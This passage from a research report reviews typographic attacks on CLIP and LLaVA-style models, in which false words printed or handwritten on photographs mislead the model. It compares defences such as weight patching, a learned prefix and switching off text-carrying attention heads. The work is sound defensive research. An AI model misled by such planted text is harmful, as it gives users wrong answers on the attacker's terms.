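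The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because these are upper limits on the error, and a higher limit for image tasks doesn't prove that the error is higher. A higher error on image tasks also wouldn't show whether a model will follow the image or the text when they conflict. The argument is weaker still for typographic attacks, because the object and the word both reach the model through the image. The imbalance would favor the word only if the language model handled text from an image much as it handles typed text, which the theory doesn't address.

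Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA 1.6 7B and Qwen2-VL 7B on 1,000 examples. A fifth were text-only, a fifth were ordinary questions about images, and the rest were questions with correct, wrong or irrelevant descriptions in equal numbers. LLaVA's accuracy with wrong descriptions rose from 28.69% to 71.25%, while its accuracy without a description fell by only two points. Telling LLaVA to focus on the image, without fine-tuning, raised its accuracy with wrong descriptions to only 34.27%.

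About 200 examples of each kind were therefore enough to change the model's behavior greatly, which fits the missing-conflicts hypothesis. LLaVA still benefited from correct descriptions after the training, so it hadn't just learned to ignore all text. Its accuracy with them was 87.56%, down from 92.32% before.

The team also varied the share of text-only data while keeping the total the same. Without any text-only examples, the fine-tuned model tended to reject descriptions whether they were right or wrong. Too much text-only data may encourage misplaced trust, but some of it seems to help a model keep using text that is useful.

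No study seems to have varied the share of text-reading or instruction data in a generative model's training and measured how easily text in images then misleads it, so whether such data causes susceptibility is untested. Comparing released models can't answer the question, because they also differ in their encoders, language models and other data. A direct test would train several copies of one model with different shares of text-reading data, with and without a few hundred photographs that contain false labels. Copies trained on larger shares should be easier to mislead if practice in reading is harmful in itself. If the problem is instead a lack of training examples in which text and image conflict, adding the falsely labelled photographs should make the copies harder to mislead at any share.

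## What changes made after pretraining reveal about the cause

A thousand extra examples were enough to make LLaVA trust wrong descriptions much less. Researchers have also altered contrastive models after pretraining to protect them from false labels, and how each repair works is a clue to what was wrong. A repair would reveal the most about the cause if it stopped false labels from misleading the model but left it able to read and recognise objects.

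### Further training on false labels

The missing-conflicts hypothesis blames a shortage of training pairs in which text and caption disagree, so the obvious remedy is to add some. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, trained CLIP further on images with misleading text. To preserve the model's other abilities, they then mixed the new weights (the model's parameters) with the old ones:

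$$\theta_{\text{patched}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.35$, for example, a weight that further training moved from 0.20 to 0.40 ends up at 0.27.

In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) compared this method with two others on OpenAI's ViT-B/32. To make the patched model, they printed wrong category names on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, trained the vision encoder on them and mixed the weights with $\alpha = 0.35$. They tested each model on ten standard image collections, on the same collections with wrong names printed on the images, and on three sets of photographs of objects with physical labels. They made the largest of these sets, RTA-100, themselves.

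| Repair | Clean images | Wrong names printed | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.55% | 34.59% | 46.82% |
| Patched weights | 59.63% | 49.93% | 55.00% |
| Linear layer | 49.50% | 37.44% | 63.61% |
| Learned prefix | 60.91% | 44.20% | 64.52% |

Patching reduced the drop in accuracy caused by printed names from 27 points to about 10, and lowered accuracy on clean images by two points. The tests included car models, aircraft and flowers, so the encoder must have learned something about misleading names in general, not just about its 100 training categories. But its accuracy rose by 15 points with printed names, the kind it had trained on, and by only 8 with real labels, so part of what it learned may have been what computer-printed text looks like.

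This was a tiny amount of data compared with CLIP's pretraining set, but conflicting pairs should have a strong effect, given the loss formula.

The result only partly supports the missing-conflicts hypothesis, which also predicts that the model will read as well as before. Azuma and Matsui didn't test reading, and the text in their training images was always false, so an encoder could have done well by losing its ability to read. In their work with LLaVA, Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by including correct descriptions as well as wrong ones.

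### Leaving the encoder alone

Another approach is to look for the object in the vector CLIP already produces. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) asked whether information about written words can be separated from information about the things those words describe. They found a deep-rooted correlation between the two in CLIP's vision encoder. They also trained a linear layer on ImageNet and 182,329 English words. The layer multiplies CLIP's output vectors by a matrix, so it can weaken some directions and keep others.

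In Azuma and Matsui's comparison, this layer raised accuracy on photographs with real labels by 17 points but lowered clean accuracy by 12. Clean accuracy fell by 8 points on ImageNet, which was part of the layer's training data, and by 18 points on car models. A layer fitted too closely to ImageNet's categories would produce this pattern. The losses could also occur because words and objects share so many directions that removing one damages the other, but these results don't establish that.

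Azuma and Matsui's own method changes even less. CLIP's text encoder receives each word as a list of numbers learned in pretraining. They put one invented word in front of every category name, as in "a photo of a [prefix] dog", and trained only the numbers for that word. The loss for an image $x$ and its copy $\tilde{x}$ with a false name is

$$L = -\ln q_c(\tilde{x}) + \lambda \sum_i p_i(x)\,\ln\frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x)}$$

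Here $q_i$ is the probability of category $i$ with the prefix, $p_i$ is the probability without it, and $c$ is the correct category. The first term is small when the model recognises the object despite the false name. The second is small when the prefix leaves the probabilities for the clean image unchanged, which stops the category names from losing their meaning. Azuma and Matsui set $\lambda$ to 3.

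In the invented example from the start of this report, the apple with the "iPod" note had a similarity of 0.25 to "apple" and 0.31 to "iPod". A successful prefix might leave the similarity to "apple" at 0.25 and lower the similarity to "iPod" to 0.24, while keeping a picture of a real iPod close to "iPod". The prefix changes only the category vectors, so the picture's vector stays the same.

The prefix raised accuracy on real labels by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) independently tested the prefix on the same OpenAI model. There, the prefix raised accuracy on SCAM's handwritten notes by 13 points, to 79.3%. Across three collections of attacks, it corrected 39% of the errors that misleading text had caused.

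This is good evidence that a model can read text in an image without relying on it. The prefix leaves the vision encoder unchanged, so the encoder captures as much text as before, and anyone who wants the model to read can leave the prefix out. In many of the photographs that misled the model, the encoder had also captured enough about the object to support the right answer. The model gave too much weight to the word relative to the object, and the prefix only partly corrects this, since printed names still lower the model's score by 17 points.

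### Switching off the parts that carry text

A vision transformer has a vector for each patch of an image and one more, the class token, from which CLIP computes a single vector for the whole image. In every layer, units called attention heads pass information between these vectors. Each head assigns the vectors weights that add up to one, and the patches with the largest weights contribute most to what the head adds to the class token.

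In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues looked for the heads that bring text into the class token. They began by training simple classifiers on the class token after each layer, using photographs with false names. Information about the object built up gradually. Information about the printed word appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers, and by the last one a classifier could identify the word more than 99% of the time. They then chose which heads to switch off:

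1. They printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the patches fell on the text.
2. They ranked the heads by this share.
3. Starting at the top, they switched off one head at a time by setting its contribution to the class token to zero. They kept a head off only if this raised accuracy on images with false names.
4. They stopped when the next useful head would have brought the loss of clean accuracy to one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had failed to help.

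They applied this procedure to five OpenCLIP models. In the reading test, a model is given a picture of a word and has to choose the matching word from a short list.

| Model | Heads off | Clean accuracy | With false names | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
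| ViT-G | 29 | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

Switching off at most a tenth of the heads raised accuracy under attack by 17 to 22 points and hardly affected clean accuracy. The gains on RTA-100 were smaller, at 12 to 17 points, probably because the team had chosen the heads using printed names. In another outside check by Lu and colleagues, the method raised an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on SCAM's handwritten notes by 19 points, to 89.0%.

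Hufe and colleagues also blurred the text in each test image, which shows how much accuracy a model can regain when the false name is illegible. Switching off heads recovered 67% to 92% of that gain, depending on the model. These few heads therefore account for most, but not all, of the text's effect on the class token.

To confirm that the heads cause the errors, the team varied how strongly these heads attended to the patches. Increasing this attention made the model more likely to choose the false name over the object, and reducing it had the opposite effect. In ViT-B, the head with the highest text score attended more to the patches when the image contained text. It also did so for some ordinary ImageNet photographs, many of which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright notices.

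Reading got worse in all five models, so Hufe and colleagues advise against using the altered versions where text matters. But the models that lost the most reading ability didn't gain the most resistance to attack. ViT-B lost 31 points on the reading test and ViT-G lost 14, yet their gains in resistance were almost the same.

The table also allows a rough test of whether susceptibility depends only on reading ability. After the change, ViT-bigG read about as well as the unaltered ViT-B (54.5% compared with 55.5%), but false names lowered its accuracy by only 6 points, compared with 27 for ViT-B. Model size explains little of this difference, because ViT-bigG lost 23 points before the change. However, a picture of a single word is easier to read than a name printed on a photograph, and the altered model may have lost more of its ability to read names on photographs, which an attack depends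 on.

### Do the studies find the same heads?

A head can attend to text without passing on what it says. Liu, Ye and colleagues at the University of Virginia raise this objection to Dyslexify's ranking, and they use a different measure in two 2026 papers. Both papers test directions in a head's output, each of which might stand for some feature of the image. For a given direction, patch $j$ scores

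$$A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

where $A_j$ is the head's attention to the patch, $V_j$ is how far the patch's content points in that direction, and $F$ is the attention-weighted average of $V$ over all patches. A head counts as a text head if its positive scores fall mainly on patches with text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* chooses the directions at random, while *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* learns a set of them for each head. In the selected heads, the team then moved all of the class token's attention from the patches to the class token itself.

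Average accuracy on RTA-100 across five OpenCLIP models was 55.1% without a repair. It rose to 68.5% with Dyslexify's published models, 71.7% with the random directions and 70.8% with the learned directions. All three methods lowered clean accuracy by about half a point. When the team instead switched off heads only if their output was stronger than usual for an image without text, the learned directions lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points and still gave 69.4% on RTA-100.

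In each study, a small minority of heads in the second half of the encoder accounts for most of the effect. The studies identify different layers, but they also searched different ones. Dyslexify's highest-scoring head in ViT-B is in layer 6 (the layers are numbered 0 to 11). Liu and colleagues selected heads only from the last fifth of the layers (10 and 11 in ViT-B), so they could not have selected this head. When they scored the whole second half, the text heads in ViT-B were spread fairly evenly, whereas ViT-H had hardly any between layers 22 and 26.

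Text information probably passes through several stages on its way to the final vector, and blocking any of them makes the text less likely to mislead the model. The two Virginia papers aren't independent evidence for this, because the same six people wrote both, using nearly the same score and the same five models.

*Label-Free Localization* compares switching off the chosen heads with switching off 20 random sets of late heads in each model, each as large as the chosen set. The random sets' average effect on accuracy under attack ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 8, while the chosen heads gained 13 to 23. Random sets also reduced clean accuracy far more. So the choice of heads matters, although in ViT-bigG the best random set came within 0.2 points of the chosen one.

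A second control complicates the idea of a "reading" circuit because it suggests that the heads respond to anything that looks like writing, whether or not it spells a word. When the team replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of heads changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B and 0.79 in ViT-H. In ViT-B, even replacing the text with a blank border gave a fairly useful ranking, so some of its "text heads" may attend to the edges of the image. Neither Virginia paper reports how much reading ability its models lose.

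### Why the repair does little for generative models

Dyslexify protects only the class token, and Hufe and colleagues warn that in models such as LLaVA, text can still reach the language model through the patch vectors. Liu and colleagues therefore switched off the text heads for every patch in the vision encoders of seven generative models. Accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by less than two points in every model, and by almost nothing in the two InternVL models. In a further test, switching off random heads from the same layers worked about as well, except on the hardest questions.

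The meaning of misleading text affects these models much more than its appearance. Lu and colleagues altered the misleading text in 600 images and asked Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 8B the same questions about each version. Accuracy was 57% with the original text and 89% without any text. Changes to the text's appearance, such as a different font or slight blurring, raised accuracy to 65% on average, while removing the text or changing its meaning raised it to 87%.

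Lu and colleagues also found that replacement text did little harm if it was unrelated to the question, even when it described something else in the picture. The language model apparently treats text as evidence when that text offers an answer to the question. This helps explain why a less susceptible encoder didn't protect LLaVA.

### From a repair to a cause

The attention heads show how a contrastive model comes to follow a false label, but not which training data caused this. Any data that rewarded reading could have produced heads that pass on text, whether because captions repeated the text in images or just because many images contained text. The five models in the Virginia papers all trained on LAION-2B, so differences between their heads can't reveal the effect of different data.

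One comparison in *Dyslexify* involves models trained on different data. Hufe and colleagues could extract printed words more easily from the vectors of an X-ray model than from those of a skin-lesion model. X-ray images often carry letters such as "R", and the team suggests that susceptibility depends on how much text the training images contain. That would support the text-share hypothesis, but the test measured only how much information about text the vectors hold, and the two models may differ in other ways. The skin-lesion model, which builds on an OpenCLIP model, lost up to 22 points to false labels even though its vectors held less information about text.

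Fixing a model with new data doesn't identify the original cause either. Training on false labels should make a model less susceptible whether it learned to rely on text from repetitive captions, from a lack of conflicts, or from both. The learned prefix also reduces susceptibility, but that doesn't show that a missing word in CLIP's prompts caused the weakness. Patching does show that the architecture isn't the obstacle, because the same encoder resists much better with slightly different weights. The likely source is therefore the training, which includes the loss and the length of training as well as the data.

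Researchers could test how training data affects the text heads by repeating Dyslexify's search on models trained on different subsets of LAION-2B. If captions that repeat visible text create these heads, a model trained on images full of text that the captions never repeat should have few of them, or switching them off should make little difference. If images with text are enough to create them, that model should have at least as many as one trained on an ordinary mix. Lin and colleagues' text-free LAION model would show how many heads the search selects when a model has seen almost no text in its training images.
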